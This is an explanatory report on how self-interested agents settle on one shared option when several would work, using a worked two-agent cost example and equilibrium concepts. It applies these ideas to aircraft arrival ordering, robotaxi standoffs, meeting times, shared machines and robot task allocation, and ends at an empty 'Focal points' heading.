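# How self-interested agents settle on one shared choice when several would work

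## What is the problem, and what would count as solving it?

Groups of decision-makers often have to act on one common plan when several would work. Two aircraft heading for the same point can pass it in either order if they keep a safe distance, but both crews have to follow the same order. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-choice consensus problem" for the task of getting agents with conflicting preferences to commit to the same option from a finite set. An agent is anything that makes its own decisions, such as a firm, a driver or a computer program. An option is a complete plan that fixes what every agent does and breaks no constraint. The problem belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and engineers meet it whenever they connect machines that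 serve different owners.

### Two agents and two options

The smallest case has two agents and two options. Agent 1 bears a cost of 10 under option 1 and 4 under option 2. Agent 2 bears 7 under option 1 and 9 under option 2. These are intrinsic costs, meaning costs before any payments. If the agents act on different options, called a mismatch, neither plan goes ahead and each agent bears 20. In the table, agent 1's cost comes first.

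| | Agent 2 acts on option 1 | Agent 2 acts on option 2 |
|--|--|--|
| Agent 1 acts on option 1 | 10, 7 | 20, 20 |
| Agent 1 acts on option 2 | 20, 20 | 4, 9 |

Agent 1 wants option 2 and has 6 at stake, while Agent 2 wants option 1 and has 2 at stake. Each would still rather accept the other's favourite than have them choose different options.

The four intrinsic costs come from Im and colleagues, who use them to illustrate their trading auction, a procedure in which agents offer payments for the options they want. Their example includes no cost for disagreement because the auction ends in a common choice. This report adds the mismatch cost of 20 to penalize methods when they fail to produce agreement.

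The general form has n agents and m options. Each agent i has a cost Cᵢⱼ for each option j, which only agent i knows. If all n agents commit to option j, agent i incurs Cᵢⱼ. If they do not all commit to the same option, every agent incurs a mismatch cost. Preferences conflict when no single option has the lowest cost for every agent. The agents are self-interested, so each minimises its own cost and follows an instruction only if doing so is in its own interest.

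Computer scientists described the same structure long before it got its present name. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) described a group of agents choosing which of m possible states to move the world into, where each agent privately values each state and may misreport that value. They pointed out that the best state can be computed directly once the agents' true preferences and the standard for a good outcome are known. In the two-agent case, this takes two additions, which give a total cost of 17 for option 1 and 13 for option 2. The hard part is learning the true numbers and then getting agent 2 to accept the result.

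The list of options also matters. In one of their examples, three agents want three different arrangements of toy blocks, and the group has six candidate arrangements. If each agent marks a candidate down for every move still needed to get from there to its own goal, the winner is nobody's first choice but is one move away from all three goals. If the list had left it out, the group would have had to settle for an arrangement with a lower total worth. The two-option example has no such compromise, which makes it hard in one respect and artificially simple in another.

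### Why both agreements are stable

An agent's best response is the choice with the lowest cost to it, given what the others are doing. If agent 2 acts on option 1, agent 1 can join it at a cost of 10 or stay apart at a cost of 20, so its best response is option 1. If agent 2 acts on option 2, joining has a cost of 4 and staying apart still has a cost of 20, so agent 1's best response is option 2. Agent 2 also does best to match agent 1, at a cost of 7 in one case and 9 in the other, rather than 20.

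A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Write aᵢ for agent i's action, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and cᵢ for agent i's cost. The actions form an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every action bᵢ open to agent i.

Im and colleagues use a generalised version in which the actions available to one agent depend on what the others do, for example when one aircraft's arrival time rules out nearby times for another.

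Both agreements in the example meet the condition. At option 1, agent 1's cost is 10 and would rise to 20 if it left; at option 2, agent 2's cost is 9 and would also rise to 20. Neither mismatch meets the condition, because either agent could cut its cost by switching to the other's option. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Both agreements remain stable for any mismatch cost above 10. At 9.5, agent 1 would prefer a mismatch to option 1, so only option 2 would be stable.

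So the equilibrium condition rules out the mismatches, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a game has several equilibria, the theory alone doesn't predict which will occur. Which one agents will play is the question of equilibrium selection, which Im and colleagues treat as the prominent example of a multi-choice consensus problem. According to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), each player has to work out which equilibrium to play and which one every other player will play, and the result can be arbitrarily bad even though each player follows an equilibrium strategy. In the example, when agent 1 chooses option 2 and agent 2 chooses option 1, each is playing its part of a different equilibrium, and together they pay 40.

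*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) studies two vehicles with different goals in a tight space. It explains that the game itself provides no single quantity that ranks the joint manoeuvres and could break the tie, so the most one can require is that the two actions be best responses to each other. Adding up the vehicles' costs would produce a ranking, but a self-interested agent has no reason to care about the sum.

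Equilibrium selection is a leading case of the problem, but not the only one. For example, a planner might list several safe schedules without checking whether each is an equilibrium of the game in which agents choose their speeds and routes. But if the agents must then pick from that list, and a mismatch leaves each of them worse off than any listed schedule would, every unanimous choice is an equilibrium of the game of picking a schedule.

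### Problems with similar names

In control theory, "consensus" usually refers to averaging. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) set out the standard model in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent holds a number and keeps shifting it towards its neighbours' numbers, at a rate equal to the sum of the differences xⱼ − xᵢ between each neighbour's number and its own. If the network is connected and links run both ways, all the numbers converge on the average of the starting values. *Non-Coherent Over-the-Air Distributed Consensus* (2026) keeps this definition, describing agents that reach a common value by repeated exchange, with the average as a special case.

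The agents in this model have no stake in the value they reach. If agent 1 starts at 2 and agent 2 at 1, with each number standing for that agent's favourite option, they agree on 1.5, which is not a plan anyone can carry out. The method also requires every agent to follow the rule. Olfati-Saber and colleagues observe that if one agent refuses to move, all the others end up agreeing with it, so a self-interested agent would have a reason to refuse. If two agents hold out for different values, the group never agrees. They discuss vehicles that each minimise a local cost while taking up a formation, but there one formation satisfies every vehicle at once. They explicitly limit their analysis to cooperative systems.

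In distributed computing, consensus means that separate processes settle on the same value even when some of them fail. The classic case is a database transaction that the machines involved must either all install or all discard. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, note that this is straightforward if the processes and the network are completely reliable. They then prove that if processes run at arbitrary speeds and messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one process may stop without warning. This is because there is no way to tell a dead process from a slow one. The result depends on the possibility of failure and does not involve preferences, whereas the two agents in the running example could be stuck even if their machines and network were perfectly reliable.

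Rabin's choice coordination problem (Rabin 1982, *The Choice Coordination Problem*) sounds closer still, since it requires processes to make a single choice from a set of alternatives. Any alternative will do, as long as they all pick the same one. If they all use the same names for the alternatives, they can take the one whose name comes first. The problem is hard because each process has its own names, so a different alternative may come first for each. Rabin's example from nature is a mite that lives on the ears of moths. A moth with both ears infested cannot hear the bats that hunt it, so the mites need to settle on one ear, which they do by leaving chemical trails.

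Bar-Noy, Ben-Or and Dolev (1989), in *Choice coordination with limited failure*, class this as a problem of breaking symmetry. Greenberg, Taubenfeld and Wang, in *Choice Coordination with Multiple Alternatives*, showed that a deterministic protocol can solve it if and only if the largest number of processes sharing an identifier is smaller than the smallest prime factor of the number of alternatives. Two identical processes can therefore settle on one of three alternatives but not on one of two. The agents in the running example have distinct identities and agree on which option is which, so they don't face Rabin's difficulty. The only difficulty left is the one he assumed away, that somebody cares which option wins.

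The last related problem is auctioning resources, where the agents may well have conflicting interests. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, gave a widely used method for dividing tasks among autonomous vehicles. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tests a version in which each robot bids for a target according to distance, robots pass the bids around, and the highest bid wins. The robots have to agree on who won which target. A robot that loses one target can bid for another, and each robot ends up with its own. In a multi-choice consensus problem, an agent that loses out has nothing else to bid for, because it has to accept the same option as everyone else. Im and colleagues give this as the reason conventional auctions do not apply directly.

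### Processes that care about the result

Some research combines fault tolerance with self-interest. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies processes that each prefer agreement on their own initial value, then agreement on another value, then no agreement. The agents in the running example rank their outcomes in the same order, with values from best to worst of 4, 10 and 20 for agent 1 and 7, 9 and 20 for agent 2.

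Halpern and Vilaça add a fairness condition, under which each working agent's value has at least its proportional chance of winning. They prove that if even one agent may crash, no fair protocol gives every agent reason to comply in all circumstances. When an agent crashes while sending its messages, another agent that received one can sometimes pretend it didn't, and so tilt the decision towards its own value. The group still agrees, but on a different value, so a test for agreement alone would not detect the manipulation. A fair equilibrium does exist if the agents face a known probability distribution over crashes and preferences that meets certain conditions. It tolerates f crashes among n agents, provided f + 1 is less than n, and agents comply because everyone is left without consensus if someone detects cheating.

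The model leaves out how much each agent has at stake. Agent 1 would lose 6 by giving way and agent 2 would lose 2, but a rule based on equal chances treats them alike.

### Tests for a proposed solution

Designers have long judged such procedures by several criteria. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein listed efficiency, stability, simplicity, the absence of a central decision-maker, and symmetry between the agents' roles, and warned that efficiency and stability sometimes conflict. Eight tests suit this problem.

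The first three concern whether the procedure produces a usable decision. *Agreement* means that all agents commit to the same option. *Feasibility* means that their choice is one of the available options. Averaging fails this test because it gives 1.5, which is not an option. *Termination* means that the procedure stops after finitely many steps, preferably within a limit known in advance, because a plan for aircraft is useless once they have arrived.

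*Willingness to take part* means that no agent does better by staying out. This depends on what an agent gets if it stays out. With a mismatch at 20, both options pass, but if agent 1 could stay out for 8, it would refuse option 1. For their auction, Im and colleagues establish a narrower property that they call procedural rationality. If an agent takes part, each move the rules prescribe is its best choice at that step.

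*Privacy* concerns how much an agent has to reveal about its costs. It matters in practice as well as in principle, because rivals can exploit this information. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, a follow-up to Ephrati and Rosenschein's proposal, lists the loss of privacy among the proposal's drawbacks, along with the need for a central agent to count the votes.

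Im and colleagues measure *total cost* by the optimality gap, the percentage by which the agents' total cost exceeds the lowest total any option offers. They measure *fairness* by the Gini index of inequality between the agents' costs, which is 0 when the costs are equal. Here are both measures for the running example, without payments.

| Outcome | Total cost | Optimality gap | Gini index | Highest individual cost |
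|--|--|--|--|--|
| Both on option 1 | 17 | 31% | 0.09 | 10 |
| Both on option 2 | 13 | 0% | 0.19 | 9 |
| Mismatch | 40 | 208% | 0 | 20 |

Option 2 has the lower total cost, and option 1 is more equal. If fairness means protecting whoever is worst off, option 2 is also fairer, because the worst-off agent's cost is 9 rather than 10. If fairness means equal chances, as in Halpern and Vilaça's condition, a coin toss is fairer than either option and costs 15 on average. The Gini index is best for the mismatch, where both agents do equally badly, so it is useful only once a procedure has been shown to produce agreement. Pareto optimality, the standard Zlotkin and Rosenschein put first, is of little help in choosing between the options. It rules out the mismatches, but both options satisfy it because switching from either to the other hurts someone.

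*Resistance to manipulation* means that no agent gains by misstating its preferences. Suppose a planner asks both agents for their costs and picks the option with the lower total. Honest reports lead to option 2. If agent 2 reports a cost of 14 for option 2 instead of its true cost of 9, the totals become 17 and 18, and the planner picks option 1. This lowers agent 2's cost by 2 and raises agent 1's by 6. Agent 1 has as much reason to overstate its cost for option 1, and once both agents exaggerate, the planner's totals have little relation to the true costs.

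## Where does it arise in scheduling, task allocation and traffic?

The shared choice can be an order of arrival, a meeting time or a division of jobs. The setting affects how much harm results when agents choose different options and whether anyone already has the power to prevent that.

| Setting | One option | Whose preferences conflict | What a mismatch does | Who decides today |
|--|--|--|--|--|
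| Aircraft meeting at a waypoint | An arrival time for every aircraft | Airlines | Two aircraft arrive too close together | Mostly air traffic control |
| Vehicles in a narrow street | Who pulls aside and who drives through | Drivers, or companies with driverless cars | The vehicles block each other | Each driver or each car's software |
| A meeting | A time when everyone is free | The participants | People turn up at different times | Usually the organiser |
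| Shared machines | A machine for every job | The users | Jobs pile up on one machine | Often the users, under the machines' rules |
| Runway departures | A slot for every flight | Airlines | Too many flights queue at once | Mostly air traffic control |
| Robots sharing jobs or charging bays | A job or bay for every robot | The robots' owners | Two robots go to the same place | The owner's software, if there is one owner |

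### Aircraft converging on a waypoint

A waypoint is a fixed position that flight routes pass through. When several aircraft are due there at about the same time, some have to speed up or slow down to keep a safe distance. Im and colleagues give each aircraft i an expected arrival time eᵢ, a change xᵢ to that time, and an urgency factor kᵢ > 0, which sets how much a change costs. The aircraft then arrives at uᵢ = eᵢ + xᵢ. A coordinator looks for the changes that

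minimise k₁x₁² + k₂x₂² + … + kₙxₙ²

subject to |uᵢ − uⱼ| ≥ D for every pair of aircraft i and j,

where D is the minimum time between arrivals. Squaring the changes makes one long delay cost more than several short ones that add up to the same time. It also makes early arrivals as costly as late ones.

The absolute value allows either aircraft in a pair to go first. If uⱼ − uᵢ ≥ D, i is ahead of j, and if uᵢ − uⱼ ≥ D, j is ahead of i. Choosing which aircraft goes first in every pair gives an arrival order. Within one order, the constraints are linear and the weighted sum of squares has a single lowest point, so each order produces exactly one plan. With n aircraft there are n! orders, which gives 2 plans for two aircraft, 6 for three and 24 for four. Im and colleagues treat n! as the maximum, and limits on how far an aircraft can change its speed could rule some orders out. The coordinator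 lists the plans, and the aircraft have to choose one.

Suppose aircraft 1 is due at 12:00:00 and aircraft 2 is due 30 seconds later. They are equally urgent and must arrive 90 seconds apart. If aircraft 1 goes first, it arrives 30 seconds early and aircraft 2 arrives 30 seconds late. If aircraft 2 goes first, it arrives 60 seconds early and aircraft 1 arrives 60 seconds late. Both plans are safe, but if each aircraft follows the plan in which it goes first, both arrive at 11:59:30, and a controller or the collision-avoidance rules would have to separate them.

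With only two aircraft, the formula alone cannot make them prefer different orders. In the example, both do better when aircraft 1 goes first, because each then changes its arrival by 30 seconds instead of 60. In general, the formula divides the change between two aircraft so that their costs have the same ratio, k₂ to k₁, in either order. The order that needs less change is therefore better for both.

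A third aircraft is enough to create a conflict. If three equally urgent aircraft are due at the same moment, one must arrive early by D, one on time and one late by D, so each wants the middle slot. Penalties that the formula leaves out can also create a conflict. Im and colleagues let each aircraft judge the plans privately, considering factors such as its fuel. If aircraft 2 can arrive early without penalty but its passengers will miss a connection if it is late, it wants to go first.

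The running example fits this pattern if option 1 puts agent 2 first and option 2 puts agent 1 first. Each agent prefers to go first. Agents 1 and 2 have costs of 10 and 7 under option 1, and 4 and 9 under option 2. The ratio of their costs changes with the order, so the costs must include something beyond the formula.

The coordinator needs every kᵢ to calculate the plans, so it must already have some estimate of each aircraft's urgency. The aircraft therefore have less privacy than the later choice among plans suggests, although their other costs can stay hidden.

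Today, airlines rarely have to settle disputes over the order themselves. Air traffic management has traditionally relied on centralised coordination, although local sectors, neighbouring sectors and network-level managers share the authority (Im, 2026, *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management*). For future traffic, Im and colleagues propose a coordinator that only ensures safe separation and leaves the choice of plan to the aircraft. They argue that growing traffic makes central control hard to scale, that air taxis and other urban aircraft will add to the strain, and that airlines do not want to share sensitive cost information. Air traffic centres that reroute flights around congestion face a related choice.

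Aircraft also cannot easily settle the matter among themselves. They broadcast their positions and expected arrival times through a system called ADS-B, but two aircraft cannot use it to negotiate directly.

### Vehicles in a narrow street

In ground traffic, the simplest case is two vehicles meeting head-on in a passage with room for one, where either could pull into a side space while the other drives through. Pulling aside takes time, so each vehicle may prefer that the other does it. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* uses this case to test driving programs.

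In simulations of 100 encounters for each pairing of programs, the vehicles passed each other every time if both had committed in advance to the same option, and failed every time if they had committed to different ones. Either program would have worked with a partner committed to the same option.

They also identify a failure that can happen even when preferences don't conflict. Two cars with identical programs in symmetrical positions make the same move, so both pull aside or both advance, when one needs to pull aside and the other to advance.

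To show that this happens on real roads, they cite two videos from 2024 of cars from a single company getting stuck, but news reports only weakly support this explanation. The first case, a jam of Cruise driverless cars in the Montrose area of Houston, appears to date from September 2023. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), several empty cars stopped at an intersection after a traffic light malfunctioned, and police directed traffic around them. Local television station KHOU 11 reported that the lights were red in all directions. Cruise told the station that its cars stop completely when they meet an obstacle or an unusual situation. The cars were therefore reacting to the lights, and there is no sign that they were waiting for one another to give way.

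The other case comes from a San Francisco parking lot where Waymo, another robotaxi company, kept its cars. ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) reports that the cars repeatedly honked at each other. The cause was a safety feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses towards the car, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, and one honk could set off a chain reaction. The cars also competed for space to some extent. Futurism's *Incessant Honking* describes footage in which some cars were trying to pass while others parked or pulled out, and all slowed to a crawl.

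Later incidents look more like the two-vehicle model. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymo cars were stuck behind a delivery van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, with a fourth behind it.

On December 6, 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. It appeared that two had hit each other and that the third, coming the other way, had stopped when it sensed them, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* also describes the apparent contact, so this was at least partly a minor collision. AI expert Banafa told California Insider that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can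 cause confusion when cars face each other in a tight space.

All of these cases involve cars from one company, which has no interest in one of its cars beating another, so they show how a mismatch can happen but are poor evidence of conflicting preferences. In October 2026, three cars with separate owners, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox, met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, the person who filmed them said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse and make room. After several attempts they were still stuck. Cars from different companies cannot communicate with each other, according to the item. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) appears to show the same scene.

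Days later, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) bases this account on a passenger's posts and photographs. A driving error caused the encounter, but the cars still needed a joint plan to get out, and the Cybercab could not back up unless the Waymo behind it moved too.

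Evidence for both Austin cases comes from people at the scene, and neither account shows what the cars' software was planning. Such meetings will probably become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October 2026, and 快科技 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250.

When driverless cars cannot clear a jam themselves, staff have to help, remotely or on the spot. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, on another jam suggests that companies may lack good systems for coping when their remote staff get more requests than they can handle. When robotaxis block other robotaxis, staff may also have to free them in a particular order. A company's staff can do this with their own cars but cannot move a competitor's.

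### Meetings, machines and runways

Meetings are the most familiar scheduling case. Suppose the two agents in the running example are people who need an hour together, and both are free at 9:00 and at 16:00. Agent 1 prefers the afternoon, which is option 2, and agent 2 prefers the morning. If each turns up at its preferred time, they don't meet and both waste an hour. In an office, the organiser usually picks the time, but two firms may have no organiser whom both accept.

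Listing the options is harder here than for the aircraft, where anyone can list the possible arrival orders. People have to disclose part of their calendars before anyone can list the times when everyone is free. Even then, the calendars do not show how much someone would dislike a meeting in a free hour.

Machines that serve several users create a similar conflict. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (Lavie and Tamir, 2025) points out that many services that allocate resources have no central authority. Researchers therefore model each job as a player that chooses its own machine. In early models, a machine works on all its jobs at once, so each job's finishing time depends on the machine's total load.

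Two users each have a job of 6 units and can choose between a fast machine that processes 3 units an hour and a slow one that processes 2. A job takes 2 hours alone on the fast machine and 3 hours alone on the slow one. If both users choose the fast machine, both wait 4 hours, and if both choose the slow one, they wait 6. The two stable assignments put the jobs on different machines, and each user prefers the one that gives them the fast machine. Failing to coordinate does less harm here than in the running example, because both jobs still get done.

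The machines' scheduling rules can leave only one stable assignment. Suppose that each machine processes one job at a time and always takes job a before job b. Job a then chooses the fast machine and finishes in 2 hours. Job b would finish after 4 hours if it waited behind job a, or after 3 on the slow machine, so it chooses the slow one. Researchers use the term "coordination mechanism" for a set of scheduling rules that shapes selfish choices in this way.

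This works because each user cares only about finishing early. Lavie and Tamir study users who care first about finishing ahead of their competitors, as in high-frequency trading, where only the fastest trader profits. In one of their examples, two equal jobs can use two identical machines, and both machines process job a first. If the jobs share a machine, job b moves to the other one and finishes at the same time as job a. Job a then follows it, because job a finishes no later by moving and pushes job b back into second place. The jobs keep moving, so no assignment is stable. The multi-choice consensus problem requires all agents to prefer agreement to disagreement, so it doesn't cover this example.

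Airlines compete similarly over departures. In Im's model of a vertiport, an airport for small aircraft in cities, each airline has its own queue and decides when its aircraft leave their stands or which runway they use, considering only its own delays. If too many aircraft leave their stands at once, they wait in line at the runway.

A runway slot is partly replaceable, because a flight that misses one can take the next. But if moving one flight would force changes to all the others, the airlines have to accept or reject a timetable as a whole, and scheduling departures becomes a problem of choosing one shared plan.

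### Robots dividing jobs

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies* gives a small example of task allocation. Two robots stand in the middle of a room with a charging bay on either side. Each bay holds one robot, and the robots must choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice. The two options are for robot 1 to go left and robot 2 right, or the reverse, so agreeing on an option means going to different bays. If both go left, they are following different options, and at least one can't charge.

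The robots in the original example have no preference between the bays. They always collide if they run the same deterministic program, but succeed half the time if each tosses a fair coin. Their preferences conflict once both prefer the same bay, for instance because it charges faster.

The researchers also tested two robot arms that sorted cubes across a shared table. When they removed the part of the program that made each arm respond to the other, the arms got in each other's way and finished the task in only 3 of 20 trials. Their interests did not conflict, but they had no way to decide which arm should use which part of the space.

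For larger teams with many jobs, the auction method of Choi, Brunet and How includes the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which alternates between two phases:

1. Each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of jobs. It repeatedly adds the job that most increases its own score and records the increase as its bid.
2. Neighbouring robots exchange their records of the highest bid for each job and who made it. A robot that finds a higher bid gives up that job and every job it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost job. It then returns to the first phase.

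If a job never becomes more valuable to a robot as the robot adds other jobs to its bundle, this process ends with no two robots holding the same job and a total score at least half of the best possible. The robots comply because they are programmed to raise the team's total score. Giving up a job to a better-placed robot helps the team, and the robot that gives it up has no interests of its own to sacrifice.

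In the running example, suppose the two robots have different owners and there are two jobs, one near and one far, with each robot able to do one. Under option 1, agent 1 does the far job at a cost of 10 and agent 2 does the near job at a cost of 7. Under option 2, agent 1 does the near job at a cost of 4 and agent 2 does the far job at a cost of 9. If each job is worth 12 to the robot that does it, and each robot bids that value minus its cost, agent 1 bids 8 for the near job and agent 2 bids 5. Agent 1 wins and agent 2 takes the far job, for a total cost of 13 instead of the 17 under option 1.

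As with the planner who adds up reported costs, agent 2 can gain by exaggerating. It can win the near job by bidding 9, and the algorithm does not charge for winning bids. The result is still conflict-free, but the guarantee about the total score now applies only to the robots' reported scores.

A self-interested robot that lost the near job could also ignore the result and head for it anyway. Both robots would then arrive at the same place, and neither would do the far job. The algorithm relies on the robots being programmed to accept the result.

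### When the problem disappears

If one authority can impose a plan, the agents do not have to agree on one. An air traffic controller can tell agent 2 to go second, and a robotaxi company can change the software in all its cars. Heise online reported that Waymo did this after the complaints about honking. The authority can prevent a mismatch without knowing anyone's costs, but it needs honest information about them to choose the plan with the lowest total cost.

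The problem also shrinks or disappears when the plan splits into independent parts. Suppose two of four aircraft are due at noon and the other two at one o'clock. Each pair then only has to settle which of its two aircraft lands first, whatever the other pair decides, so the four don't have to agree on one of 24 arrival orders. If all four are due far enough apart, each can keep its own arrival time without any agreement.

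Finally, one option may be best for everyone. If agent 2's cost for option 1 were 11 instead of 7, both agents would prefer option 2. Both acting on option 1 would still be a Nash equilibrium, but a worse one for both agents. Each knows only its own costs, so they would still have to discover that they agree, though neither would have any reason to hide its preference.

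## Why can agents that all want agreement fail to agree?

Suppose the two agents in the running example choose once, at the same time and without talking first. Both want their choices to match, but they can still choose differently, even if both think carefully.

### Both agents pick their favourite

In the simplest failure, each agent acts on its own favourite option. Both then pay 20, although both would have done better by agreeing on either option.

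Agents can fail to agree even when neither is stubborn. Each knows only its own costs, so it might assume the other is equally likely to choose either option. Agent 1 then expects a cost of 12 from option 2 (the average of 4 and 20) and 15 from option 1, so it chooses option 2. Agent 2 expects 13.5 from option 1 and 14.5 from option 2, so it chooses option 1, and a mismatch is certain.

An agent gives way only if it is confident enough that the other won't. Let q be the probability that agent 2 acts on option 1. Agent 1 expects to pay

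10q + 20(1 − q) for option 1, and 20q + 4(1 − q) for option 2.

Option 1 is cheaper for agent 1 when q is above 8/13, or about 62%. Now let p be the probability that agent 1 acts on option 1. Agent 2 expects to pay

7p + 20(1 − p) for option 1, and 20p + 9(1 − p) for option 2.

Option 2 is better for agent 2 when p is below 11/24, that is, when agent 2 thinks agent 1 is more than 54% likely to insist on option 2.

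### Predicting the other agent doesn't help

Agent 1 might expect agent 2 to choose option 1 and so choose it too. If agent 2 reasons the same way, it chooses option 2. Each has picked the other's favourite, and they still pay 20 each. If both foresee this, each returns to its own favourite. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps an agent thinks ahead. Each extra step reverses an agent's choice, so the two match only if one has taken an odd number of steps more than the other, and the costs do not determine how many steps either should take.

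Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) explain in *The Pizza Night Game* that best-response reasoning identifies the equilibria but cannot single out one of them. Both agreements are equilibria, and there is a third in which both agents randomise, with probabilities equal to the two thresholds above. If agent 2 picks option 1 with probability 8/13, agent 1 expects to do equally well with either option. If agent 1 picks option 1 with probability 11/24, agent 2 is indifferent too. Neither can then gain by changing its choice alone.

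| Outcome | Probability | Cost to agents 1 and 2 |
|--|--|--|
| Both act on option 1 | 11/24 × 8/13 = 28% | 10, 7 |
| Both act on option 2 | 13/24 × 5/13 = 21% | 4, 9 |
| Each acts on its own favourite | 13/24 × 8/13 = 33% | 20, 20 |
| Each acts on the other's favourite | 11/24 × 5/13 = 18% | 20, 20 |

The agents match only 49% of the time. Agent 1's expected cost is about 13.8 and agent 2's is about 14.0, although even under the agreement each likes less, agent 1's cost would be only 10 and agent 2's only 9.

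In this equilibrium, each agent's probabilities depend, oddly, on the other agent's costs, because they are set to make the other agent indifferent. Agent 1 has 6 at stake and insists on its favourite 54% of the time, while agent 2 has only 2 at stake and insists 62% of the time. Option 1 therefore comes up more often than option 2, despite its higher total cost. An indifferent agent also loses nothing by choosing differently, so it has no reason to use these exact probabilities, which makes them more useful as a benchmark for failure to agree than as advice on how to choose.

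A harsher penalty for disagreement would hardly help. If the penalty were 100 instead of 20, then by the same calculation the agents would match 50% of the time, and each would expect to lose about 54. The harsher penalty makes both insisting and giving way riskier, since the other agent may do the same.

### Identical agents in identical positions

When an option requires agents to take different roles, as in the narrow street, identical agents can fail to agree even if neither cares which role it gets. A short proof shows that no deterministic rule prevents this failure.

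Suppose both agents run the same deterministic program, a rule f that turns what an agent observes into an action. If both observe s, both do f(s). The option requires two different actions, so they cannot carry it out, whatever the rule is. Trying again doesn't help if they began in the same internal state, because after making the same move they are still in the same state and observe the same thing, and this remains true at every later step. Two robotaxis of the same make, facing each other in a narrow street, could in principle repeat the same moves forever.

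In practice, small differences in position or timing often break the symmetry. Randomness can break it too, but not reliably in one attempt. If each of the two vehicles independently pulls aside with probability r, the chance that exactly one does is 2r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of one half when r is one half.

In the running example, running identical programs can help the agents choose the same option. If both could see all the costs and followed the rule "choose the option with the lower total", both would choose option 2. But if the rule can refer only to "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", two copies always choose different options. The agents need shared names for the options as well as a shared rule. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey (2024) study a related difficulty, in which two departments of an organisation search for compatible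 procedures. Because the departments have no common language for describing the game, Ballard and Boosey focus on symmetric equilibria, in which both departments follow the same strategy.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

If best responses leave several equilibria, a further rule might narrow them to one. Harsanyi and Selten (1988) developed the best-known set of such rules in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Two of their ideas, payoff dominance and risk dominance, are simple enough to apply to the running example.

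One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent does better in it. Both agreements in the example payoff-dominate the equilibrium in which the agents randomise, but neither payoff-dominates the other. When agents prefer different options, no option can payoff-dominate all the others, so the agents cannot use payoff dominance to choose one.

Risk dominance compares agreements by how much the agents would lose by leaving them. With two agents and two options, the risk-dominant agreement is found by calculating what each agent would lose if it alone left an agreement, multiplying the two losses, and picking the agreement with the larger product.

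| | Agent 1's loss from leaving | Agent 2's loss from leaving | Product |
|--|--|--|--|
| Option 1 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 130 |
| Option 2 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 20 − 9 = 11 | 176 |

Option 2 is risk-dominant, meaning that the product of the agents' losses from switching alone is larger for option 2 than for option 1. The option with the larger product requires less trust between the agents. To choose option 2 willingly, agent 1 must believe there is at least a 38% chance that agent 2 will choose it, and agent 2 must believe there is at least a 54% chance that agent 1 will. For option 1, the minimum chances are 62% and 46%. Before rounding, the two minimums add up to 93% for option 2 and 107% for option 1.

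The risk-dominant option here also has the lowest total cost, but it doesn't always. Suppose one option cost the agents 1 and 15 and another cost them 9 each, with a mismatch still at 20. The products would be 95 and 121, so risk dominance would pick the second option, although its total is 18 rather than 16. If a mismatch cost more than 33, risk dominance would pick the first option. In general, risk dominance favours the option with the lower total when a mismatch costs enough.

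An advantage of risk dominance over adding up costs is that the agents need no common unit. If agent 1 measured its costs in cents instead of dollars, both products would grow a hundredfold, so the ranking would stay the same.

But to calculate the products, each agent needs to know the other's private costs for both options and for a mismatch. If they ask each other, an agent may exaggerate its costs, just as it may when a planner adds up reported costs. If agent 2 again reported 14 for option 2, that option's product would fall to 96 and option 1 would win.

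Each agent must also expect the other to use risk dominance, but agent 2 could instead propose the option with the more equal costs, which is option 1. Both rules are reasonable, so the agents now have to agree on a rule, and they disagree about that for the same reason as before.

People don't reliably follow these rules even when the rules select the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which one of two equilibria was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and only half the participants chose the action that led to it.

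### Focal points

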